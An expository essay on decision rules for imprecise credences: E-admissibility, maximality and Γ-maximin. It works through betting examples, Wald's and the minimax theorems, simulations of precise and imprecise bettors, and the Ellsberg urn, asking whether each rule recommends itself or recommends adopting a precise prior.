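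If a point in a convex set has nothing in the set both above it and to its right, then some straight line through the point has the whole set on one side and the region above and to the right on the other. An upward-sloping line would cut into that region, so the line's slope must correspond to a pair of non-negative weights for the two states. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a probability function under which no option in the set is better than the chosen one. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

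We can apply the theorem to strategies by plotting each one by its average payoff in each state, weighted by the probabilities of the problems. When A has a 0.9 chance of being offered, refusing both bets lies at (0, 0), accepting only B at (1.5, −1), and accepting whichever is offered at (−7.5, 12.5). No strategy lies above and to the right of (0, 0) unless the agent may randomize. If it always accepts B but accepts A only one time in nine, its average payoff is 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in sunshine, so maximality then rules out refusing both.

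The theorem may still apply to an agent that cannot randomize if the agent expects a broad enough range of problems. The paper requires that, for every probability function p, the agent is certain that the coming problem will have only one best option under p. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example that meets this condition. The agent will be offered a ticket that pays 10 pounds if a tennis player wins, at a price that is equally likely to be anything in a given range. Whatever the probability of a win, buying and declining are equally good at only one price, and that price has a probability of 0.

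The same ticket on rain, in dollars and with a price between 0 and 10, shows how a broad range of prices can serve the same purpose as randomizing. With a range of credences from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality permits both buying and refusing at every price from 1 to 8 dollars. Suppose the agent buys when the price is below 2 dollars or between 4 and 6, and refuses otherwise. It buys 40% of the time and spends an average of 1.20 dollars. If it instead bought whenever the price was below 4 dollars, it would buy and win just as often but spend only 80 cents on average. This strategy is better by an average of 40 cents whether or not it rains, and it is exactly what an agent with a prior of 0.4 would follow. Any strategy that buys at some range of prices and refuses at some lower range can be improved in the same way, so maximality forbids it.

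Either randomized strategies or a broad range of problems is enough, but in both cases the agent also needs precise probabilities for the problems. Suppose the chance that A is offered ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent accepts A with probability x and B with probability y. If A has a chance of 0.9 and rain a probability of 0.8, this strategy is worth y − 4.5x. If A has a chance of 0.1 and rain a probability of 0.1, it is worth 1.25x − 6.75y. These values cannot both be positive, since y would have to be more than 4.5 times x and x more than 5.4 times y. So no strategy beats refusing both bets under every probability function in the agent's set, and maximality permits refusing them.

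This is a realistic defence of maximality, because an agent whose evidence is too weak to support a precise probability of rain will seldom have one for every decision it may face. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that it is troubling enough if an agent would have to give up its strategy once it had enough evidence to make those probabilities precise. That is a fair objection to a rule meant to hold in all circumstances, but it gives an agent without that evidence no reason to change anything now.

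Wald's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the prior lies in the agent's credal set. If the set contains only the probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, maximality permits the agent to set its cut-off price for the ticket as if its prior were 0.5, since no other cut-off is better at both 0.1 and 0.8. E-admissibility permits only the cut-offs for 0.1 and 0.8. The two rules permit the same options if the set is closed and convex and every mixture of options is available. Schervish and colleagues show that closure matters by giving an example in which the set is convex but omits part of its boundary, and an option is maximal but not E-admissible even though the agent can randomize.

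### Precise credences that the evidence leaves optional

Levi held that someone who has a definite probability but cannot identify it must still make every possible decision as if the same number were correct. He exempted agents with imprecise credences from this commitment, but under complete independence, E-admissibility brings it back when applied to strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues suspect that present-day supporters of E-admissibility may not welcome this.

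They deny that planning to choose by a single prior makes the agent's opinion precise. An agent whose credence in rain is exactly 0.6 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing Bet A, but an agent that only plans to choose as if it had that credence is still not indifferent. It has reasons to reject some strategies, but these need not be reasons to reject any particular option when it makes the choice.

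A closer comparison is with permissivism about precise credences, the view that everyone should have exact credences but that the same evidence often allows several. A permissivist may hold that the evidence about rain allows any credence from 0.1 to 0.8, and E-admissibility allows an imprecise agent the same strategies that those credences would yield. In the lecture handout, Pettigrew writes that an agent that chooses a strategy and sticks to it ends up with a version of permissivism, but the joint paper leaves open how far apart the two positions are.

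The permissivist and the imprecise agent can still choose differently when a bet is offered. A permissivist with a credence of 0.5 who is offered Bet A thinks that accepting is better. An imprecise agent may have planned to accept either bet, but when it considers Bet A afresh, its rule permits refusing, so it may refuse if it is free to reconsider. If it always carries out its plan, the two will make the same choices and differ only in how they compare the options they did not take.

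## Whether staying imprecise remains permissible

A rule that permits an agent to adopt a precise prior may also permit it to stay imprecise. To determine whether it does, the agent has to evaluate staying imprecise, which requires predicting its own behaviour. E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options, so how well the agent does by following either rule depends on how it picks among those options.

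### Picking at random

Suppose again that a fair coin decides whether the bookmaker offers Bet A or Bet B, and that the agent tosses its own coin to decide whether to accept. At every probability of rain, always accepting is worth 2.5 dollars and always refusing is worth 0, so tossing a coin is worth 1.25 dollars. If the agent adopted 0.5 as its probability of rain, it would accept either bet. Under every member of the credal set, adopting 0.5 is therefore worth 1.25 dollars more than staying imprecise, so both rules forbid staying imprecise.

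The agent should pay at most the same 1.25 dollars to adopt 0.5, since at any lower fee adopting it is still better under every member. If the agent can only toss coins or adopt 0.5, its own rule requires it to pay 1.20 dollars to become precise. But if it can resolve for free to accept both bets, it has no reason to pay, because that would also earn it 1.25 dollars.

Other priors in the credal set do not have this advantage:

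| Prior adopted | Gain over tossing a coin | Gain at p = 0.1 | Gain at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (accept only A) | 6.25 − 12.5p | 5 | −3.75 |
| 0.5 (accept either) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 (accept only B) | 12.5p − 6.25 | −5 | 3.75 |

Both rules permit the agent to go on tossing coins if adopting 0.1 is the only rewrite available, because tossing coins is better at a credence of 0.8. If all three rewrites are available, both rules permit any of them and forbid only staying imprecise.

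Pettigrew and colleagues prove that E-admissibility forbids random picking under fairly mild conditions. Under any one member of the credal set, the expected value of a random pick is the average of the permitted options' expected values, weighted by their chances of being picked. This average is lower than the best option's value unless all the permitted options are equally good. So random picking is not best under any member if each member gives some chance to problems in which the rule permits an option that is not best under that member. The proof covers any method that gives each permitted option some chance. It also covers an agent that uses no randomizing device but is unsure what it will pick and has precise probabilities for its own picks.

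Random picking can be harmless when the agent knows which decision is coming. If the bookmaker is certain to offer only Bet A, accepting and refusing are equally good at a probability of 0.6, so tossing a coin is as good as either and is E-admissible. This depends on the credal set containing 0.6. If the set held only 0.1 and 0.8, accepting and refusing would each be E-admissible, but tossing a coin to decide would not be.

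Maximality is harder to violate, because a single alternative has to be better under every member. Suppose the agent accepts A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. This is worth 5 − 7.5p, which is 4.25 at a probability of 0.1 and −1 at 0.8. Accepting either bet and accepting only B both do worse at 0.1, and accepting only A does worse at 0.8. As long as the alternatives do not themselves involve randomizing, maximality therefore permits this kind of lopsided randomizing, which E-admissibility forbids. The exception disappears under the conditions that made the two rules agree earlier. If the agent has precise probabilities for a broad enough range of problems, maximality also forbids random picking, unless maximality hardly ever leaves a choice open.

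Picking at random loses money in the example of the 10-dollar ticket on rain with a random price. If the agent tosses a coin at every price its rule leaves open, from 1 to 8 dollars, it buys 45% of the time and spends an average of 1.62 dollars per offer. An agent with a prior of 0.45 buys just as often, but it buys the cheapest tickets and spends an average of 1.01 dollars. This leaves it 61 cents better off per offer on average, whether or not it rains.

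This saving is 1.25 dollars times the square of the range's width, so it shrinks quickly as the range narrows. For an agent whose probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.4, it is little more than a cent. For the agent with the wider range, any prior between about 0.31 and 0.59, not just the midpoint, is better than tossing coins under every member of the credal set.

### Pettigrew's earlier calculations

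The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* considers an agent that always picks at random and gives one of two states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. The agent will choose among three options whose payoffs are whole numbers up to some maximum, with every combination of payoffs equally likely. The post compares following each of six rules for imprecise credences with adopting the midpoint, 0.35. Adopting the midpoint does better by every rule's standards.

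For E-admissibility and maximality, this means the midpoint had a higher expected utility than staying imprecise under every member of the credal set. The most lopsided result concerned Global Dominance, a very permissive rule that forbids an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option. The highest expected utility of following that rule and picking at random was below the lowest expected utility of adopting 0.35.

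*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) extended the calculations to choices between two options, with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the six rules in the draft, only maximizing expected utility by the midpoint recommended itself for every credal set of this kind. E-admissibility lost to the midpoint rule for all the ranges plotted, which started at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. It also lost in a case with three states and in one with three options and a range from 0.3 to 0.6. In the three-option case, every member of the credal set also ranked E-admissibility above maximality, as one would expect if the more permissive rule leaves more to chance. Pettigrew concluded that results like these rule out the rivals of expected utility theory as accounts of means-ends rationality.

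The draft used a tie-breaker instead of a coin. The tie-breaker is a proposition about whether the agent will take the first or the second option when its rule permits both, and the agent could have imprecise credences about this too. The size of that imprecision did not affect the results. Because the options were in arbitrary order, an agent that always took the first would do as well on average as one that tossed a coin. This kind of tie-breaker cannot describe an agent whose picks depend on what the options are, such as one that settles every open choice by the probability 0.5.

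Pettigrew and colleagues allowed for such agents in 2025 by evaluating picking strategies one at a time. As a result, they no longer claim to rule out E-admissibility and maximality. They argue instead that these rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves, since both permit adopting a prior. The earlier argument now shows only that these rules often forbid random picking, so anyone who defends them has to explain how an agent should pick when they leave several options open.

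### An agent that already picks as one prior would

Now suppose that the agent's probabilities still run from 0.1 to 0.8 but that it is disposed to accept whichever bet comes. Staying imprecise and adopting a precise probability of 0.5 are each worth 2.5, so both rules permit the change if it is free. If the change costs anything, both rules forbid it, because it is worse than staying under every member of the agent's credal set. An agent that tosses coins, by contrast, should pay up to 1.25 dollars for the same change.

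This agent may still adopt some other prior. Adopting 0.1 would be worth 3.75 more than staying if the probability of rain were 0.1, so both rules permit it at any price up to 3.75. Staying is always permissible too, whatever rewrites are available, because the agent's present picks are the best available under some members of its credal set, such as 0.5, and no rewrite can be better under those members. The agent is therefore reflectively consistent, but it is not reflectively stable, because its rule would also let it change.

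A simple habit is not enough to make an agent coordinated. An agent that accepts whenever its rule allows looks coordinated when the offers are A and B. But suppose the bookmaker changes the amounts so that each bet, against rain or on rain, wins 10 dollars or loses 15. At probability p of rain, the bets are worth 10 − 25p and 25p − 15 dollars respectively. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the agent's rule still lets it accept or refuse either bet, but accepting whichever is offered loses 2.5 dollars on average, whatever the probability of rain. An agent with a prior of 0.5 would refuse both. Always refusing would also avoid the loss, but it does badly with A and B.

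An agent can handle both pairs by consulting the same member of the credal set whenever the rule leaves a choice open. If it does this and can rely on itself to keep doing it, it already makes the choices it would make after adopting that member as its prior, so the rewrite would not improve anything.

### No definite opinion about one's own picks

An agent with too little evidence for a precise probability of rain may have no better evidence about its own future choices. Pettigrew and colleagues represent such an agent's forecast of its choices by a set of strategies, not a single one. Suppose the agent is sure that it will choose in line with some prior probability of rain between 0.1 and 0.8, but has no probabilities for which prior that will be. Staying imprecise then amounts to a set of three strategies: accepting only bet A, accepting either bet, and accepting only bet B.

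E-admissibility and maximality say nothing about how to compare a single strategy with a set of them, so the paper has to extend the rules. It considers two standards for saying that a rewrite is better than staying under a given probability function:

- On the strict standard, the rewrite has to be worth more than every strategy in the set.
- On the looser standard, the rewrite has to be worth at least as much as every strategy in the set and more than at least one of them.

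Under the strict standard, E-admissibility permits staying imprecise, because whatever the probability of rain, the set already contains a strategy that no rewrite can beat. Under the looser standard, it forbids staying imprecise, because every member of the credal set ranks some rewrite above it. At a probability of 0.2, accepting only A is worth 5, while the other two strategies are worth 2.5 and −2.5, so adopting 0.2 is better than leaving the choice of strategy open. Likewise, adopting 0.5 is better at 0.5, and adopting 0.7 is better at 0.7.

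However, these are different rewrites, and maximality rules out staying only if a single rewrite is better at every probability. Adopting 0.5 does not qualify, because at a probability of 0.2 the agent might earn more by staying, if it turned out to accept only A. Adopting 0.2 does not qualify either, because it does badly at 0.7. Maximality therefore permits the agent to stay even by the looser standard.

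A defender of E-admissibility need not accept the looser standard. It has some appeal, since under each member of the credal set the recommended rewrite can do no worse than staying and might do better. But the agent could be uncertain about its own picks too, with each member of an enlarged credal set assigning probabilities to the weather, the offer and the pick. One member might assign probability 0.2 to rain and probability 1 to the agent accepting only A. Under that member staying is worth 5 and no option is worth more, so ordinary E-admissibility permits staying. Forbidding it would require assuming that every member assigns some positive probability to picks that do not match its own probability of rain. An agent with so little opinion about its picks seems to have no good reason to assume that. The case against staying is therefore weaker here than it was for an agent that tosses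 coins.

Maximality does not always permit staying imprecise either. Suppose the agent will use the same coin to decide whether to accept each bet, and knows only that the coin's chance of telling it to accept is between 0.2 and 0.8. Staying imprecise is then worth between $0.50 and $2, whatever the weather. Adopting a credence of 0.5 is worth $2.50, which is more than any value in that range, so both rules forbid staying imprecise by either standard. The agent's uncertainty about its own choices can help make staying imprecise permissible only if it might turn out to favour one bet over the other.

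Pettigrew and colleagues also find it hard to see how anyone would carry out an imprecise picking strategy, except perhaps with a coin of unknown bias. They add that the defence fails once the agent learns enough to form precise probabilities for its picks. An agent that logs its decisions might well learn enough to do this.

One might try to avoid the problem by valuing a rule as if, in each state, the agent got the best outcome that any permitted option would have had. Staying imprecise then looks excellent, but so does a rule that permits everything. Another suggestion is that an agent with several permitted options should gather more evidence or consult an expert. Pettigrew and colleagues ask why those possibilities were not already among its options.

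### Precise and imprecise bettors in simulations

An agent might also be moved by a record of precise bettors earning more, such as the one provided by a series of simulations by Mantas Radzvilas, William Peden and co-authors. In their 2024 paper, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, simulated bettors watched tosses of a coin whose bias they did not know. In each game they saw four tosses and could bet on the fifth or abstain. For a randomly chosen price δ between 0 and 1, a bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, and a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ. The bettors played 1,000 games with each coin and remembered every toss. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of five chances of heads (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

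The precise bettor, called Stan, starts with a flat prior over the possible biases. After h heads in n tosses, Stan's probability of heads is (1 + h)/(2 + n). The imprecise bettors start with a range from 0.01 to 0.99 and update each prior separately, so their range becomes (1 + h)/(100 + n) to (99 + h)/(100 + n). After 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability of heads is 0.93, while the imprecise range still runs from 0.2 to 0.98.

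The imprecise bettors share this range but use different decision rules. Dominance is the rule that Pettigrew calls Global Dominance, with random picking among the permitted options. Optimist gives an option's highest expected payoff a weight of 3/4 and its lowest a weight of 1/4. When the chance of heads was 0.9, their choices over 1,000 games averaged:

| Bettor | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Abstained | Picked at random |
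|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 898.9 | 101.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist | 868.6 | 131.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Γ-maximin | 830.4 | 92.9 | 76.7 | 0 |
| Dominance | 830.4 | 92.9 | 0 | 76.7 |

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* that Stan earned the most overall. None of the nine rules for imprecise credences beat it at any coin bias, although some matched it when the coin was closer to fair. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which counts against recommending imprecision as a form of caution. Bettors that abstained early had no winnings to cover later losses.

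The Dominance bettor's results are also relevant to E-admissibility and maximality, because all three rules permit the same options in this game. They permit every option when the price falls inside the agent's range and only the better bet when it falls outside. The Dominance bettor therefore acts as a follower of E-admissibility would if it picked at random from the permitted options. When the price is inside the range, its average expected payoff is zero, because heads and tails have exactly opposite expected payoffs and abstaining pays nothing. The Γ-maximin bettor abstains in those same games, and the two had similar profits, the lowest of the imprecise rules in the table. Random picking also adds variation in both directions, and Dominance had by far the most net losses.

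The Optimist bettor did best among the imprecise ones, but its rule hardly uses imprecision. The rule is equivalent to betting on heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of the bettor's range, (50 + h)/(100 + n), and on tails whenever the price is above it. A precise bettor that began as if it had already seen 100 tosses, half of them heads, would make the same bets. Stan begins as if it had seen only two tosses, so it learns faster than the Optimist.

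*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the true chance of heads is 0.9, the bettors have seen eight heads in nine tosses, and the price is 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 0.82, so it bets on heads. Optimist's range runs from 0.08 to 0.98, with a midpoint of 0.53, so it bets on tails and can expect to lose 0.2. Starting near one half does no harm if the coin is fair, which fits the finding that Optimist falls behind Stan only when the bias is extreme.

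Peden and colleagues also describe an imprecise bettor that matches Stan when it uses the Optimist rule. It starts with the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, and instead of updating prior by prior, it uses statistical confidence intervals that shrink quickly as tosses come in. Peden and colleagues add that ordinary imprecise bettors would do better if they started with a narrower credal set, though it would represent their initial ignorance less faithfully.

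The simulated bettors could not change their rules when others did better. Even if they could, a record like this would give them little new reason to become precise. If every price is equally likely, the Dominance bettor can work out before the first toss that betting by the midpoint of its range would gain it, on average, a quarter of the range's squared width per game, whatever the coin's bias. Over 1,000 games the gain comes to about 4.6, where the most one can win on a single bet is 1, and half of it comes in the first 20 games. By the end, the range is only 0.02 wide and there is almost nothing left to gain, so a record gathered on this coin comes too late to help in betting on it.

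Records from many earlier coins would be more useful, but mainly as evidence of how common strong biases are among coins. That evidence should affect the agent's opinion about the next coin whether or not its credences are precise. Stan's record gives the Optimist bettor a reason to learn faster. It could do so by adopting Stan's prior, but the confidence-interval bettor shows that it could also learn faster while staying imprecise.

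Radzvilas and colleagues do not think their results alone are a reason to give up imprecise credences. They suggest that the choice depends on the agent's purpose, so an AI system built to reason as people do might keep a wide credal set, while one built for practical success might not. Peden and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could keep its intervals as a record of what the evidence supports, but make decisions by constructing a precise agent with similar beliefs and preferences and acting as that agent would.

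## Γ-maximin and the least favorable prior

A Γ-maximin agent can usually predict its own choices, because its rule seldom permits more than one option. Under fairly mild conditions, an expected utility maximizer with a suitable prior could choose the same policy that Γ-maximin selects. This seldom means that the Γ-maximin agent should adopt that prior, because the prior changes with the decisions the agent expects to face, and other policies often maximize expected utility under it too.

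### The minimax theorem for policies

A policy here is a picking strategy that may use a randomizing device, such as a coin, and may cover several decisions in a row. Γ-maximin selects the policy π whose lowest expected utility Vₚ(π) over the credal set P is highest. The minimax theorem, which goes back to a result John von Neumann published in 1928, says that

max over π of [min over p in P of Vₚ(π)] = min over p in P of [max over π of Vₚ(π)].

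On the left, the agent commits to a policy, and we then find the member of P under which that policy does worst. On the right, the agent learns which member of P to use and responds with the best policy under it. Let M(p) be the value of that best response. The right-hand side is the minimum of M(p) over P, and any member of P that attains this minimum is a least favorable prior. The right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, since an agent that knows the prior can ignore it. By the theorem, the two sides are equal.

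*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves the equality for finitely many states, bounded utilities and a closed, convex credal set, if the agent may randomize. A least favorable prior then exists, and so does a Γ-maximin policy if there are finitely many options to randomize over. The equality also holds for agents that expect to learn something before they act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) derives it from a game in which a bookmaker picks a member of the credal set, the agent then sees some evidence and acts, and the bookmaker gains whatever the agent loses. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves it for agents that act for a fixed number of steps and learn by trial and error which of finitely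 many environments they are in.

It takes three steps to get from the theorem to the claim about expected utility:

1. Let π₀ be a Γ-maximin policy and v its lowest expected utility. Then Vₚ(π₀) ≥ v for every p in P.
2. Let p₀ be a least favorable prior. By the theorem, M(p₀) = v, so no policy is worth more than v under p₀.
3. Under p₀, then, π₀ is worth at least v and at most v. It is worth exactly v, which is the most that any policy can achieve under p₀.

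So π₀ maximizes expected utility under p₀. In addition, no member of P gives π₀ a lower expected utility than p₀ does.

Suppose the bookmaker will offer Bet A and then Bet B. If the probability of rain is p, the best policy has an expected value M(p) of 15 − 25p dollars when p is below 0.4, 5 dollars when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 25p − 10 dollars when p is above 0.6. M(p) is therefore lowest when p is from 0.4 to 0.6. The Γ-maximin agent secures this minimum of 5 dollars by accepting both bets, and an agent with a prior of 0.5 would also accept both.

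Grünwald and Halpern (2014) appeal to this kind of agreement in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* to defend worst-case rules against the charge of pessimism. They point out that the worst-case policy is often the one an agent would choose with a very spread-out prior, which few people would call pessimistic. This defense is fair for the two bets together, where the least favorable priors lie near the middle of the agent's range, but less fair for Bet A alone, where they lie at the rainy end.

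### What happens without the conditions

An agent that can't randomize may choose an option that no prior supports. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between 10 dollars if it rains, 10 dollars if it doesn't and a sure 4 dollars. If its probabilities of rain range from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected values of the two bets are 1 and 2 dollars, so Γ-maximin selects the sure 4, which isn't the best option under any prior. An agent that can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets will do that instead. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit this use of a coin to Howard Raiffa, who suggested it in 1961 for bets on an urn.

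The equality can fail if the credal set is not convex. Suppose an agent wins 1 dollar if it guesses correctly whether it will rain, and its credal set contains only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Under either probability, the better guess has an expected value of 0.7. But no policy can guarantee an expected value above 0.5 under both, and the agent gets 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose its guess. Adding all the probabilities in between restores the equality, because at 0.5 the best guess is also worth only 0.5. Adding them doesn't change what a Γ-maximin agent chooses, because a policy's expected value at an intermediate probability can't be lower than at both ends. So an agent whose credal set is not convex may choose as if it held a prior outside that set.

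The set of probabilities must also be closed if the rule is always to prefer an option that has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, rescaled here, the probability of rain can be any number greater than 0.4 and at most 0.75. A bet that pays $10 if it rains then has a higher expected value than a sure $4 under every probability in the set, but the lower limit of the expected value is $4 for both. An agent that compares only these limits will treat the two options as equally good.

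### A different prior for each menu

The least favorable prior depends on which decisions the agent expects to face, as Bets A and B illustrate:

| What the bookmaker will offer | Γ-maximin policy | Lowest expected value | Least favorable priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and then B | Accept both | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Only A | Refuse | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Only B | Refuse | 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| A or B, by the toss of a fair coin | Accept whichever comes | 2.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
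| A with chance 0.9, otherwise B | Accept B, and accept A one time in nine | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Γ-maximin requires refusing each of A and B when it is the only bet on offer, but no single probability of rain supports both refusals.

For the 10-dollar ticket on rain with a random price, the least favorable prior also depends on which trades the agent may make, even though its evidence about the weather stays the same. If the agent may only buy or decline, the least favorable prior is 0.1, and the agent buys below 1 dollar. If it may only sell or decline, the least favorable prior is 0.8, and it sells above 8 dollars. If it may do either, the least favorable prior is 0.5, so it buys below 5 dollars and sells above 5 dollars.

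A prior suited to one task can be very bad for another. Grünwald and Dawid's framework covers a forecaster penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. This forecaster's least favorable prior is the member of the credal set with the highest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. For an agent that must estimate a number and is penalized by the square of its error, the least favorable prior is the member with the highest variance.

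Suppose the number is 0, 1 or 2 and the credal set contains every distribution over these values. Entropy is highest when each value has probability 1/3. Variance is highest when 0 and 2 each have probability 1/2. The second prior leads to a sensible estimate of 1, which is never off by more than 1. But an agent that adopted this prior would be certain that the number was not 1. If it had to give a forecast and the number was 1, its penalty would be infinite.

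This dependence remains even if the agent treats everything it will ever face as one large menu. A single prior would then support a single policy for the agent's whole future, but the agent would have to recompute that prior whenever its expectations about what it would be offered changed. News that a bookmaker has started buying tickets as well as selling them could move the prior from 0.1 to 0.5 without being evidence about rain. An agent with a precise credence in rain has no reason to change it on hearing such news, so the least favorable prior is better understood as a feature of the agent's decision problem than as an opinion about the weather.

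### Ties under the least favorable prior

Even for a fixed menu, the least favorable prior may not identify the Γ-maximin policy. The derivation shows that every Γ-maximin policy is best under that prior, but other policies may be equally good under it and much worse under other priors.

Suppose the agent again wins 1 dollar for a correct guess, and its credal set now contains every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. If it guesses by tossing a fair coin, its expected winnings are 0.5 whatever the probability of rain. The least favorable prior is 0.5, where guessing "rain", guessing "no rain" and tossing the coin all have expected winnings of 0.5. An agent that adopted this prior could therefore guess "rain" every time, although its expected winnings would be only 0.3 if the probability of rain were 0.3. Grünwald and Dawid discuss the same game with a credal set that contains every probability,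 and remark that finding the least favorable prior is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the right policy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues make the point for learning agents. Under any fixed prior, some policy that never randomizes is optimal, but it need not solve the worst-case problem. They also describe an extreme case in which an unrestricted credal set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to an environment where nothing the agent does earns any reward. This prior is least favorable, and Γ-maximin gives no guidance because every policy has a lowest expected utility of 0. They therefore work mainly with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of what an agent that knew the environment would earn. In their experiments, policies that minimized worst-case regret were more robust than policies based on a uniform prior.

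A tie also matters when the bookmaker offers A with chance 0.9 and B with chance 0.1. The only least favorable prior is 0.6, at which A is worth exactly 0. An agent that adopted 0.6 would accept B but have no preference about A. Always accepting A would make its policy worth −3.5 at a probability of rain of 0.8, and always refusing A would make it worth −0.75 at 0.1. The agent can secure 0.5 throughout the range only by accepting A one time in nine, and a credence of 0.6 gives it no reason to prefer that frequency to any other.

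Ties do no harm if all the tied policies have the same consequences, and they can't arise if only one policy is best under the prior. For example, a forecaster penalized by the squared error of its stated probability of rain has only one best forecast at a prior of 0.5, which is 0.5. That forecast also has the lowest worst-case penalty when the credences run from 0.3 to 0.7. When the ticket's price is random, an agent with a prior of 0.5 is indifferent only if the price is exactly 5 dollars, which has a probability of 0.

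Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that a Γ-maximin agent always chooses as if it maximized expected utility, even though its preferences may differ from an expected utility maximizer's. That difference can affect behaviour when randomizing costs money. A Γ-maximin agent that had to guess the weather and had no coin would pay up to 20 cents to use one, because tossing it raises the agent's lowest expected winnings from 30 cents to 50. An expected utility maximizer would pay nothing, because under any prior at least one of the guesses is as good as the toss.

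### How Γ-maximin rejects its own picks

So far the agent has chosen whole policies. It could instead apply Γ-maximin to each decision as it comes up, which is what following the rule ordinarily means. Pettigrew and colleagues ask whether deciding this way is acceptable by Γ-maximin's own standard. Their example is the urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, which people often cite in favour of rules like Γ-maximin.

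The urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing a black ball can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent will face one of two problems, with these payoffs in pounds:

| Problem | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First | Bet on black, plus 1 pound | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
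| Second | Bet on red or yellow, plus 1 pound | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Second | Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Γ-maximin selects the bet on red in the first problem and the bet on black or yellow in the second. Many people choose the same way, apparently because they know the exact chances of winning these two bets. No expected utility maximizer could make both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be at most 7/30 and the second requires it to be at least 13/30.

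Suppose that each problem has a probability of one half. If the ball is red, the rule's picks earn 10 in the first problem and 0 in the second. If it is black or yellow, they earn 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The average is 5 in either case. The opposite picks earn 1 in one problem and 11 in the other, whatever the colour, for an average of 6. So under every member of the credal set, the rule's picks are worth 5 and the opposite picks are worth 6. Γ-maximin therefore requires the opposite picks when the agent chooses between these strategies, although it forbids them when the agent considers each problem separately.

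The extra pound accounts for the difference between 5 and 6. Pettigrew and colleagues add it because people who favour the bets with known chances would give something up for them. A Γ-maximin agent would make the same picks at any premium below 3.33 pounds, and in every state those picks would yield less than the opposite ones by the full premium. The agent pays to avoid an uncertainty about the black balls that cancels out across the two problems. It can take advantage of this cancellation only while it doesn't know which problem it will face.

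Pettigrew and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that popular rules for imprecise credences "never straightforwardly undermine themselves". That holds for E-admissibility and maximality but not for Γ-maximin, as they state in their introduction and as the urn example shows. Γ-maximin permits only one option in each problem, so only one strategy complies with it, and Γ-maximin forbids that strategy.

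The same result holds for bets A and B when a fair coin decides which one the bookmaker offers. A Γ-maximin agent that waits for the offer refuses either bet and earns nothing, although accepting whichever one is offered would be worth 2.5. The agent can't use B to offset the risk of A, as it does when it is offered both.

Investors face a similar situation, which Greinecker and Kuzmics analyse in detail. Economists have used Γ-maximin, which they call "maxmin expected utility", to explain why some people stay out of the stock market. In the ticket example, an agent that applied the rule to each price as it came up would buy below 1 dollar, sell above 8 and decline at every price in between. It would earn an average of 75 cents per offer if it rains and 1.75 dollars if it doesn't. Buying below 5 dollars and selling above that earns an average of 2.50 dollars in either case.

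Greinecker and Kuzmics explain why declining to trade over a range of prices is wasteful. The agent could instead buy at prices from 1 dollar to 4.50 and sell at prices from 4.50 to 8. It would then buy as often as it sold in this range, paying 2.75 dollars on average and receiving 6.25. Because these extra purchases and sales balance, the average gain from them doesn't depend on the weather. They prove that an investor who can place limit orders, which set in advance how much to trade at each price, will therefore trade like some expected utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk. If the investor has a set of probability functions, that maximizer's prior lies in the set or among the averages and limits of its members.

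Pettigrew and colleagues have a more general result of this kind. It applies when the agent has precise probabilities for a broad enough range of problems, the same condition that constrained maximality. Every strategy that Γ-maximin permits then almost surely chooses according to a single prior. So if applying Γ-maximin to each problem separately gives choices that don't fit any single prior, Γ-maximin forbids the strategy of making those choices.

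This condition does not always hold. If an agent can only buy tickets, its choices match a single prior, 0.1, whether it plans ahead or takes each price as it comes, so the choices Γ-maximin recommends there meet its own standard. The conflict arises when the agent might face decisions that expose it to opposite risks. With Bets A and B, an agent that can't randomize should still refuse both unless the chance of A is between 3/8 and 2/3. An agent that can randomize should give up refusing both at any precise chance strictly between 0 and 1.

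Imprecise probabilities for the offers can also remove the conflict. If the chance of A can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, no policy has a lowest expected value above 0, and Γ-maximin again selects refusing both. The minimax theorem still guarantees a prior that supports this policy, but only if we first make the joint credal set for offers and weather convex. One such prior gives each offer a probability of one half, and gives rain a probability of 0.73 if the offer is A and 0.17 if it is B. An agent that adopted this prior would treat the bookmaker's offer as strong evidence about the weather, even though the two are independent under every member of its original set.

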